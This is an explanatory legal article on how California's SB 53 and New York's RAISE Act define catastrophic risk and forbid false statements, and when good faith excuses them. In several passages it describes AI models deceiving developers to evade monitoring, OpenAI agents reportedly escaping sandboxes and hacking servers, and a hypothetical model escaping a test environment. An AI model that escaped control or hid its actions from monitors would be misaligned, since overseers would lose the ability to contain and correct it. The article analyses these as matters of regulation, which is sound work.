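# False-statement rules and good-faith exceptions in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

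## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act require AI developers to disclose?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) require companies that train the most capable AI models to publish how they assess and manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. Both laws also forbid false or misleading statements on these subjects. Companies write their own safety rules and must follow them, but neither law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

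### How the laws came about

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a full shutdown capability and annual independent audits, with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for recommendations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the resulting report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), took no position on any particular bill.

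Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report came out. In July he expanded the bill with disclosure requirements that drew on the report's recommendations. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the requirements as a way to turn promises that leading developers had already made into law. An Assembly committee analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and called its approach "very light-touch". The main dates are:

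- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 19, 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, on the condition that New York's legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signs the amendments, a date that AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* takes from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.
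- January 1, 2027: the amended RAISE Act takes effect.

The amendments repealed New York's original text. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of California's definitions and disclosure duties, often word for word. The description below therefore covers California's version and mentions New York's only where omitting it might mislead the reader.

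### Which developers the laws cover

Coverage depends first on how much computation was used to train a model. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It becomes a "frontier model" once its training has used more than 10^26 computing operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations a second a little over three years. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications, according to the full text of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

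A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model, so the law covers a company even before it finishes its first one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers, those with revenue above a set threshold, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments.

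These thresholds may change. According to the California Department of Technology's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the three definitions. The legislature would have to make any change. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general rewrite the definitions by regulation.

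### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties refer back to one definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm is large enough if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. It must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of these things:

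- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An incident must meet the definition's requirements for both scale and kind. The Future of Privacy Forum's overview lists these as alternatives, which makes the law look far broader than it is. If a chatbot gave thousands of patients ordinary bad medical advice, the definition would not cover the incident, no matter how many died, because bad advice is not one of the listed kinds.

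The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares also does not count as property damage.

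### What developers must publish

The document a large developer needs first is its frontier AI framework. The company must write it, put it into practice, comply with it and publish it conspicuously on its website. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, which appear in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* in this order:

1. how the framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices;
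2. the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the mitigations that follow from those assessments;
4. the review of assessments and mitigations before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updates to the framework, and the test for when a modified model needs a new report;
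7. cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
8. the response to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance to ensure that the company carries all this out;
10. risks from the company's own internal use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

SB 53 specifies the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide how to address them. For instance, a developer must explain how it sets its danger thresholds, but it chooses where they lie. It must also explain its approach to outside assessors, although the statute doesn't separately require it to hire one. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) include the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

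The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report need only include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. New York will require the same seven items from every frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

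A large developer must also include in its report summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. These summaries contain most of the report's safety information. Instead of producing a separate document, the developer can put everything in its system card, the longer account of tests and safeguards that many developers already publish alongside a model.

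Companies may redact what they publish, but only where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the public text.

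### What goes to the state in confidence

SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a company that uses a powerful new model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report on it. Large developers must, however, send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing.

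Incident reports go to the same office. The statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

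Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's general deadline is 72 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal that Cal OES describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

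Under these definitions, a break-in by an AI system that injures nobody and causes less than a billion dollars in damage fits none of the first three kinds, and it fits the fourth only if the model also deceived its developer. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered the narrower coverage a mistake.

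The internal-use summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so the public doesn't see them. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. For details about a company's risks, outsiders depend on its framework, its transparency reports and whatever else it chooses to tell them.

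### Why the laws include a rule about truth

In California's code, the false-statement rule directly follows these disclosure duties in the same section. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. New York's rule has the same wording, and in both states a large developer that breaks it faces a civil penalty.

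SB 53 sets no safety limit that an inspector could measure independently. California's building code does, as Bommasani and colleagues mention, by limiting the height of a stair to 7.5 inches. Under SB 53, the developer chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and summarizes its own results, so a reader has little to check the company's claims against except its own words. The duty to comply stops a developer from publishing a demanding framework and then ignoring it. That duty does not stop the developer from misreporting a test result or understating a danger that the framework never mentions, so SB 53 also has a false-statement rule.

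This arrangement follows the principle of "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues use the phrase to mean that government should draw on what developers know about their own technology "while ensuring claims can be independently validated". Their main evidence is historical cases in which an industry knew more than the public and said something different from what it knew. Tobacco companies had internal research confirming that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

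A rule against misleading statements targets that conduct but covers only part of what the report recommended. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the tobacco case that transparency is insufficient without independent verification. SB 53 does not require an audit. When Newsom signed it, the report's three co-leads wrote that the law "moves us towards" their principles (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

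AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) objects that developers still write most of the disclosures themselves and that companies' risk reports have underestimated threats. It also notes that Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

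The objection has merit, because a rule against false statements works only if someone can discover that a statement is false. Litigation exposed tobacco companies' files, but decades late. SB 53 offers a faster route by protecting employees who work on these risks when they report a violation to the attorney general. But this helps only if such an employee knows of the falsehood and decides to report it.

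### Five legal terms

Arguments about the false-statement rule use a few terms from older law on misleading statements. The sale of a used car can illustrate all of them.

A fact is *material* if it is important enough to affect the judgment of a reasonable person who relies on the statement. For a used car buyer, the car's true mileage is material but the brand of its floor mats is not. SB 53 also uses the word more loosely, to mean something close to "substantial", in the phrases "material risk" and "material modification".

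A *half-truth* is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out. For example, someone selling a car might say that it has had one previous owner without adding that the owner was a rental company with hundreds of customers.

*Puffery* is praise so general that courts treat it as incapable of misleading anyone, such as "the best little car in town". *Boilerplate* is standard wording that would fit almost any case, such as a warning on a sales form that used vehicles may need repairs. A buyer learns nothing from that warning about the particular car being sold.

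A *safe harbor* protects a speaker from liability if they meet stated conditions. Suppose a state barred lawsuits over later defects against any dealer who gave the buyer an independent inspection report. A dealer who did so would know before the sale that they were protected. SB 53 allows something similar for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the federal rule, and does so, counts as complying with the state's.

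## Which statements does California's law forbid?

Section 22757.12(e)(1) of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by Public.Law, forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" on certain subjects. Under paragraph (A), no frontier developer may make one about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk. Under paragraph (B), large frontier developers also may not make one about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks.

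The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk at length but does not define "statement", "material" or "misleading". Courts will have to work out what those words cover. Their one general instruction is to construe the act liberally so that it achieves its purposes.

### Whom the rule binds, and on what subjects

The rule binds the developer, meaning the person or company that trained or began to train the model. It does not bind others who talk about the model, such as investors, trade associations or outside laboratories that tested it. Paragraph (A) covers only statements about the developer's own models. If a company falsely claimed that a rival's model could design a virus, the rival would have to rely on another law.

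A developer's own models include those it has never released. The definition of catastrophic risk covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so a false claim about a model that runs only inside the company can break the rule. However, the rule may not cover a statement about a model that is partway through its first training run, because a model becomes a frontier model only when its training passes 10^26 operations. A model built by further training an existing frontier model is already past that threshold, because the count includes the earlier training.

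Paragraph (A) covers false statements about a developer's management of risk as well as about the risk itself. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, mentions only statements about the risk itself, which would let a company invent safeguards as long as it was honest about the danger. Under the actual text, a developer that accurately reports that its model could help someone make a nerve agent still violates paragraph (A) if it falsely claims that a filter blocks every such request.

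Paragraph (B) largely overlaps with paragraph (A), which already forbids a developer to lie about its management of catastrophic risk. The act defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so a large developer that lies about following its framework has usually lied about managing those risks too. Paragraph (B) matters most for procedural claims. For example, a company that falsely says it held the annual review its framework promises can't defend itself by arguing that the review was administrative rather than part of managing catastrophic risk.

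Smaller developers don't have to publish a framework, and paragraph (B) doesn't apply to them even if they do. A smaller developer that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary framework would probably still violate paragraph (A). But it would face no civil penalty under SB 53, because the penalties apply only to large frontier developers, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) notes.

### What counts as a statement

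The rule plainly covers statements in frameworks and transparency reports. It is less clear whether it also covers what a company says elsewhere, but the text suggests that it does. Nothing in the rule confines it to the documents that SB 53 requires. The legislature did limit the next subdivision, on redactions, to cases where a developer "publishes documents to comply with this section", and it could have limited the false-statement rule in the same way.

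The penalty clause supports the same reading. It lists making a forbidden statement as a separate violation from failing to publish a compliant document. If only required documents could contain forbidden statements, listing that violation separately would add little.

In ordinary English, a statement can be spoken or written. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a securities case, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a 1933 dictionary that defined the word as a "written or oral communication" of facts, arguments and the like. The Court declined to decide what counts as a statement under the securities rule before it, so the definition is only a starting point. Still, a blog post, a podcast interview and a spokesperson's email to a reporter all seem to qualify. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, assumed this.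 They used podcasts and blog posts as examples when they disagreed about whether the rule would discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk.

The word "statement" also covers testimony to a legislative committee, but a lawsuit over testimony would run into constitutional limits on punishing speech more readily than a lawsuit over a system card.

It is less clear whether the false-statement rule covers confidential filings, such as the internal-use summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. A developer could argue that the rule covers only public statements because the law is about transparency to the public. But the legislature wrote in its findings that reporting should provide "the government and the public with timely and accurate information", and a false summary deprives the government of accurate information. Even if a court held that the rule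 does not cover private filings, the state could argue that a false summary is not a "compliant document" and seek a penalty on that ground.

A memo from one employee to another is different because it isn't a statement to anyone outside the company. If the rule covered internal memos, any overoptimistic email could be a violation. Investigators would care about such memos mainly as evidence of what the company knew when it made public statements.

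### When a company answers for its employees

The act does not address statements by employees. Its rule binds only the developer, so California could not use it to sue a developer's engineers. But under ordinary agency law, an employer is generally responsible for what its employees say in the course of their jobs. A chief executive or press officer who describes the company's safety tests in an interview is speaking for the company.

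An engineer who speculates on a personal account about a model that another team is testing probably isn't speaking for the company. A harder case is the head of a company's biology testing who posts results under her own name, on an account marked "views my own". A court would probably consider whether describing those tests was part of her job, whether the company approved or shared the post, and how a reasonable reader would understand it. The disclaimer would help the company, but it probably shouldn't be decisive, because she ran the tests and nobody outside the company can check them.

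Employees who report a danger to the attorney general are not speaking for the developer, so the developer has not made a false statement if their report contains an honest mistake. SB 53 protects these employees if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a serious danger or a violation.

### Material to whom?

A false statement breaks the rule only if it is materially false, and judging that requires some idea of who the reader is. In securities law the reader is the investor, and in consumer law it is usually the buyer. SB 53 names neither, and it excludes a fall in a company's share price from the damage that can make a risk catastrophic, which suggests that the legislature was not mainly trying to protect shareholders. The best available guide to the intended reader is again the finding that mentions the government and the public.

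Those two audiences would notice different things. Suppose a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model answers more than 50% of the questions on a virology test correctly. The developer reports a score of 31%, when the true figure was 52%. Most of the public wouldn't know what either number meant, but a state official who reads safety frameworks would see at once that the true score calls for stronger safeguards.

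A sensible test would be whether the error would matter to a reasonable person who uses this kind of information, including the officials and researchers through whom the public usually hears about it. If courts considered only what an ordinary person would notice, developers could most safely falsify the most technical claims in a system card, which would defeat the purpose of the law. No wording in the act requires the broader test, but the instruction to read the act liberally favors it.

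A wrong date for a safety test would usually be immaterial to everyone, but it would be material if it concealed that the company had tested an earlier, weaker version of the model.

Under the text of SB 53, a developer breaks the rule by making the statement, even if no one believed it or was harmed by it. This makes sense in a law about catastrophes, since a rule that applied only after the damage would come too late. Someone who sues for fraud, by contrast, normally has to prove that they relied on the lie and lost something as a result.

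### Silence and half-truths

The rule forbids false or misleading statements, but its text does not mention omissions. *Macquarie* is useful here because the Supreme Court had to decide when an omission counts as misleading.

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a subsidiary that stored bulk liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content close to 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%.

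Moab Partners sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b), a federal rule against securities fraud. The rule forbids untrue statements of material fact, and it forbids leaving out a material fact when the omission makes the "statements made" misleading. A separate regulation required companies to disclose known trends that were likely to affect their business, and Moab argued that Macquarie's failure to do so was enough to support its claim.

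The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not *pure omissions*, even when another rule required the speaker to disclose the fact. In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents he had dessert is a half-truth, while not mentioning it at all is a pure omission.

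Moab also argued that investors know companies must report such trends, so they take silence to mean there are none. The justices rejected this argument because it would turn every missing disclosure into a misleading statement. They noted that Congress did create liability, in section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, for leaving a legally required fact out of a registration statement.

*Macquarie* is a good analogy for SB 53, but it does not bind a court interpreting that law. It concerns a federal rule and a private investor's lawsuit, while SB 53 is a state law that the attorney general enforces. SB 53's false-statement rule contains nothing like section 11(a) and has even less language about omissions than Rule 10b-5(b), so pure silence is unlikely to break it. Half-truths almost certainly can, because "misleading" would add nothing to "false" if it didn't cover some statements that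 are literally true.

A developer that releases a new frontier model without any transparency report commits a pure omission. It has violated its duty to publish, for which a large developer can face a penalty, but it has not made a misleading statement. Suppose instead that it publishes a report describing four dangerous-capability tests in which the model did well and omits a fifth in which the model did badly. That report is a half-truth because readers will assume that the four results give a fair picture.

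Many real cases will be less clear. A developer might write that an outside laboratory tested its model before release, without adding that the laboratory had only two days. Whether this misleads depends on the rest of the report. The omission matters a great deal if the developer cites the test as its main reason for thinking the model safe, but it may not matter if the developer mentions the test in passing among many others. *Macquarie* doesn't resolve this, because the justices expressly left open when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth. The problem will come up often under SB 53 because the law requires large developers to provide summaries, which always leave things out.

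Redactions can also create half-truths. The developer's note about what it removed shows readers that something is missing, but it doesn't correct the remaining text. If a developer redacts a failed test and leaves the sentence "the model passed all our tests", that sentence is still false.

A true statement can also become false later. A company might write on its website that it tests models on a network with no internet connection, then change its practice a year later and leave the page up. If the claim is part of its framework, a large developer must publish a material change within 30 days. Readers will understand that a dated blog post describes the past. An undated page in the present tense is a harder case, because the rule forbids a developer to "make" a false statement and does not specify whether keeping one online counts.

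### What the rule leaves out

Most of what AI companies say about safety is not about catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. A company would not break this rule by falsely claiming that its chatbot is suitable for children, keeps medical records private or treats job applicants fairly. Lying about a fraud problem that could cost its customers $40 million in total would not break it either. The definition's exclusions narrow the rule further. For example, a statement about the dangers of the federal government's lawful use of a model would probably fall outside it.

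The legislature narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk as the bill progressed. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, it folded in a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" and added exemptions. Each cut to the definition also reduced the range of statements that a developer must get right. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, however, so a company that deceives consumers about ordinary harms can still be sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

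Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". A developer that had denied a danger could therefore argue that the danger was too remote to qualify, so its denial was not about catastrophic risk. This argument shouldn't help a developer that said its model posed no such risk, because that statement was false if the risk qualified and true if it was too remote. The argument is stronger when the developer exaggerated a safeguard against a danger that never came close to the threshold.

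General praise is also likely to fall outside the rule. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a hack by the company's AI agents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an email that a company spokesperson sent to the Associated Press after the suit: "We take misalignment seriously." Misalignment means that an AI system acts against its developer's instructions or goals. SB 53 has no exception for puffery, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove a sentence like that materially false. The spokesperson also wrote that OpenAI had published independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The rule could apply to those claims because they are about things that did or didn't happen.

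### A claim about containment

Claims about how a company contains its models during testing are borderline cases under the rule. Suppose a large developer writes on its blog, "We test experimental models in sealed environments under constant monitoring." One of its frontier models then escapes through a flaw in the testing software and breaks into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to a few million dollars.

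The environment was not sealed, so part of the post was false. The parties would dispute whether the post concerned catastrophic risk. The developer would argue that the post didn't mention catastrophes, that isolating test software is ordinary computer security, and that the damage was far below $1 billion.

The state would have a good answer, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and one that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A sandbox, or sealed testing environment, is meant to prevent both, and it prevents small escapes and disastrous ones by the same means. The developer's framework has to cover models that get around oversight. If it lists sandboxes among its safeguards, the developer would find it hard to claim that its blog post was about something else.

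The small amount of damage shouldn't matter, because the rule depends on what the statement was about, not on what happened afterward. But the developer's position would be much stronger if the model had been too weak for an escape to foreseeably contribute to a catastrophe.

The incident-reporting duty rarely covers an escape that injures nobody, so the developer might not have had to report the escape to California. It could still have violated the false-statement rule when it published the post.

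"Constant monitoring" could be a half-truth if software recorded everything the model did but nobody read the alerts on weekends. The phrase would be literally accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that someone would notice an escape. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, whose caption cites the UCL and nuisance law, similarly alleges that OpenAI assured the public of secure sandboxes and robust monitoring but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

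### Lying about a framework and breaking it

A company can violate the false-statement rule without violating its duty to comply with its framework, in subdivision (a) of the same section, and vice versa. Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and that the company will fix any serious weakness before release. The company releases a model, and an interviewer asks about the test.

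| | The company tells the truth | The company lies |
|---|---|---|
| The company follows its framework | The laboratory finds a serious weakness. The company fixes it, releases the model and describes what happened. It violates neither rule. | The laboratory finds a serious weakness. The company fixes it and releases the model, but says that the laboratory found nothing. It violates only the false-statement rule. |
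| The company breaks its framework | The company releases the model before the laboratory has finished, and admits it. It violates only the duty to comply. | The company releases the model with no outside test, and says that the laboratory approved it. It violates both rules. |

The example uses an interview rather than the transparency report because false results in the report might also violate the duty to publish a compliant document.

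Breaking a promise does not by itself make the promise a false statement. If a company intends to use an outside laboratory for testing when it publishes its framework but later changes its mind, it violates the duty to comply with the framework. The framework would have been misleading from the start only if the company never meant to keep the promise, or if it described the tests as an existing practice when there weren't any.

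A company that skips the test and says nothing about it also violates only the duty to comply, at least at first. But it must publish a transparency report to release the model lawfully. If the report lists the steps the company took under its framework but omits the skipped test, the company has probably told a half-truth.

The good-faith exception applies to the false-statement rule but not to the duty to comply. This could matter in disputes over what a framework requires. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required because the model wasn't autonomous enough. If the watchdog was right, an honest and reasonable misreading might excuse OpenAI for saying it had complied, but would not excuse its failure to comply.

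## When does good faith excuse a false statement?

In the text that Public.Law reproduces, section 22757.12(e)(2) excuses a false statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". The text joins these conditions with "and", so an honest but careless statement still breaks the rule.

### What the two conditions mean

SB 53 defines neither "good faith" nor "reasonable", so courts will probably start from the ordinary legal meanings. Good faith concerns what the speaker actually believed. A developer makes a statement in good faith if it honestly thinks the statement is true, but not if it has no idea whether the statement is true. English judges treated such indifference as fraud in *Derry v. Peek* (1889), and American courts have mostly followed them.

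Half-truths call for a slightly stricter reading of good faith. A company that chooses accurate words to create a false impression believes every word, but it is still being dishonest. To act in good faith, it should have to believe that the statement as a whole gives a fair picture.

A statement is reasonable if a careful developer in the same position would have been willing to make it. The clause is in the past tense, so a court should look at what the developer knew or could have found out when it made the statement, not at what came out later. The setting is also one of the circumstances. An executive who misremembers a percentage in a live interview has a better excuse than a company that prints the wrong figure in a system card after weeks of drafting.

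The ban does not mention state of mind, so without the exception, a developer would break the law by making a false statement that it had every reason to believe. Lawyers call this strict liability. The exception excuses developers that were both honest and careful, which makes the rule close to negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. California already has a similar rule for private lawsuits. Section 1710 of its Civil Code defines deceit to include an untrue assertion by someone with "no reasonable ground for believing it to be true".

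SB 53's exception requires honesty as well as care. Suppose a sound test indicates that a model is safe, but the executive who announces the result is privately convinced, without any evidence, that it is wrong. Because the executive was dishonest, the exception does not apply if the result turns out to be wrong. If the result is right, the statement was true and there is no violation.

### How the exception entered the bill

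In July 2025, SB 53 had a false-statement rule but no exception. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, described a flat ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The committee's amendments, which Wiener accepted, extended the ban to statements about whether a developer had followed its safety protocol (the bill's earlier name for the framework) but didn't add an exception.

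In that version, a developer that made an honest and careful mistake would still have broken the law. Its state of mind would have affected only the size of the penalty. An unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe would have carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a developer could have avoided paying for its first such violation by fixing the problem within 30 days of a notice. Knowing violations would have carried higher penalties.

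The California Chamber of Commerce, writing with other technology trade groups, objected that the ban had no intent standard and asked for the word "intentionally", or at least "intentionally or recklessly". Under either wording, the state could not have penalized ordinary carelessness. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the Chamber's witness, Ronak Daylami, also told the committee that developers shouldn't face liability for "good faith attempts to meet paperwork requirements", but she was talking about enforcement in general, not about false statements.

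The September 5 amendments added the exception, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared a new analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a second hearing on September 11. It listed the exception among the changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", along with a lower maximum penalty and the removal of a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

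Removing the audits also made the exception harder to police. An auditor would have checked every year whether a company had substantially followed its own protocol, and the findings would have been good evidence of whether the company's claims of compliance were reasonable.

The legislative record does not show who proposed the exception's wording. The Chamber's coalition probably had some influence, since it had complained about this point. At the September hearing, Wiener said he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also attributed the last amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. CalMatters' transcript shows that neither man mentioned the exception and no legislator asked about it. The Assembly passed the bill the next day, a week after the exception first appeared.

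In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. That fairly describes the September amendments overall, but on this point the industry got only part of what it wanted. The final rule still covers honest carelessness, which both the Chamber's proposal and the "knowingly" standard in New York's original RAISE Act would have excused. The coalition no longer asked for an intent standard in its September letter, at least in the excerpts the committee printed, but it still complained that the bill "risks punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes".

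### Four statements about one model

Suppose a large developer releases a frontier model and writes in its system card, "This model gives people without scientific training no meaningful help in making a biological weapon." Four months later, outside researchers show that the model helps such people a great deal. The statement was about catastrophic risk and was materially false, so the developer broke the rule unless the good-faith exception applies.

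If the developer tested the model properly and made an honest error, the exception should protect it. Say it gave 150 volunteers a set of laboratory tasks, let half of them use the model, and found no difference between the two groups. Two outside biologists checked the design. The researchers who later proved the developer wrong used a prompting technique that nobody knew about when the card came out.

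If the card had claimed that the model "cannot help anyone", a court might have found the claim unreasonable however good the trial was, because a trial of 150 people can miss a modest effect. The developer would also lose its protection if it repeated the card's actual statement after reading the researchers' results, because that would be a new statement made under new circumstances.

Now suppose the developer ran no test. Its head of safety sincerely assumed that the model was as harmless as the previous one, although the company had trained it on far more biology. The statement was honest, but the exception doesn't cover it, because a careful developer would have tested the model before making such a claim. The developer could have written, "We have not tested this model's knowledge of biology, but we expect it to resemble the previous model's." That expectation might still have been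 unreasonable, given the extra training, but readers would have known that no test supported it.

A lie is the easiest case. If the developer knew that the volunteers who used the model did twice as well as the others, and published the sentence anyway, the statement would fail the good-faith condition. A line in the card about the limits of all testing would not excuse it.

Forecasts are harder to judge, because an honest forecast can fail without having been false. Suppose the card also states, "We expect our filter to block at least 99% of requests for help with weapons over the coming year," but the filter blocks 93%. By making this forecast, the developer implied only that it expected this result and had some basis for expecting it. If the filter had blocked 99.6% of such requests in realistic tests before release, both were true, and the developer might not need the exception. But if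 its security staff had warned that attackers usually get around a new filter within weeks, the forecast was probably both misleading and unreasonable from the start.

### How a company "believes" something

These examples assume that everyone at the developer knows the same things, but one employee may know something that another doesn't. For example, on Monday an evaluator discovers that the biology trial used an outdated version of the model. On Tuesday a writer who hasn't heard about this publishes the result, and on Wednesday the chief executive repeats it on a podcast. Neither the writer nor the chief executive lied, but someone at the company knew the result was wrong.

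Federal courts applying other laws have differed on whether to combine employees' knowledge when deciding what a company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew in deciding whether a bank had knowingly failed to report large cash withdrawals. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), another appeals court refused to combine employees' knowledge in a securities fraud case. It looked at the officials who made or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it.

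The *Southland* approach seems better suited to good faith. If every employee was honest, it would be odd to call the company dishonest because no one put two pieces of information together. The approach still covers a manager who knowingly passes a false figure to a writer who doesn't know it is false. An executive who avoids asking about a test because she fears the answer should also fail the good-faith condition.

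The reasonableness condition is more useful for the outdated model. A careful company, whatever its size, checks with the people who ran a test before it publishes the result and gives them a quick way to report mistakes. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code also treats an employer as having notice of what its agent knows and should, with ordinary care, pass on. A developer therefore can't expect to protect itself by keeping its spokespeople ignorant. It might still have an excuse on Tuesday, a day after the evaluator's discovery, but it would have a weaker one if it was still making the claim a month later.

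### Which records would help

Section 22757.12 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of what they redact, but it doesn't require them to keep the evidence behind their other statements. A developer that may need the good-faith exception has good reason to keep that evidence.

The most useful record would connect each claim in a system card to the test that supports it, along with the exact model version, date, prompts and raw results. Drafts with reviewers' comments would show who checked the claim and who objected to it. An objection need not ruin the developer's case. If a biologist complained that the trial was too small, and the company asked a statistician to check before publishing, the exchange is evidence of care. Deleting her comment and publishing the card that afternoon would be evidence against the company.

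Reports from outside evaluators would help show good faith if the evaluators had enough time and access to do the work. An AI-written summary of the results would be weak evidence unless someone had checked it against the results. A company can also show that its lawyers reviewed the statement, but if it relies on their advice as a defense, it may have to disclose that advice.

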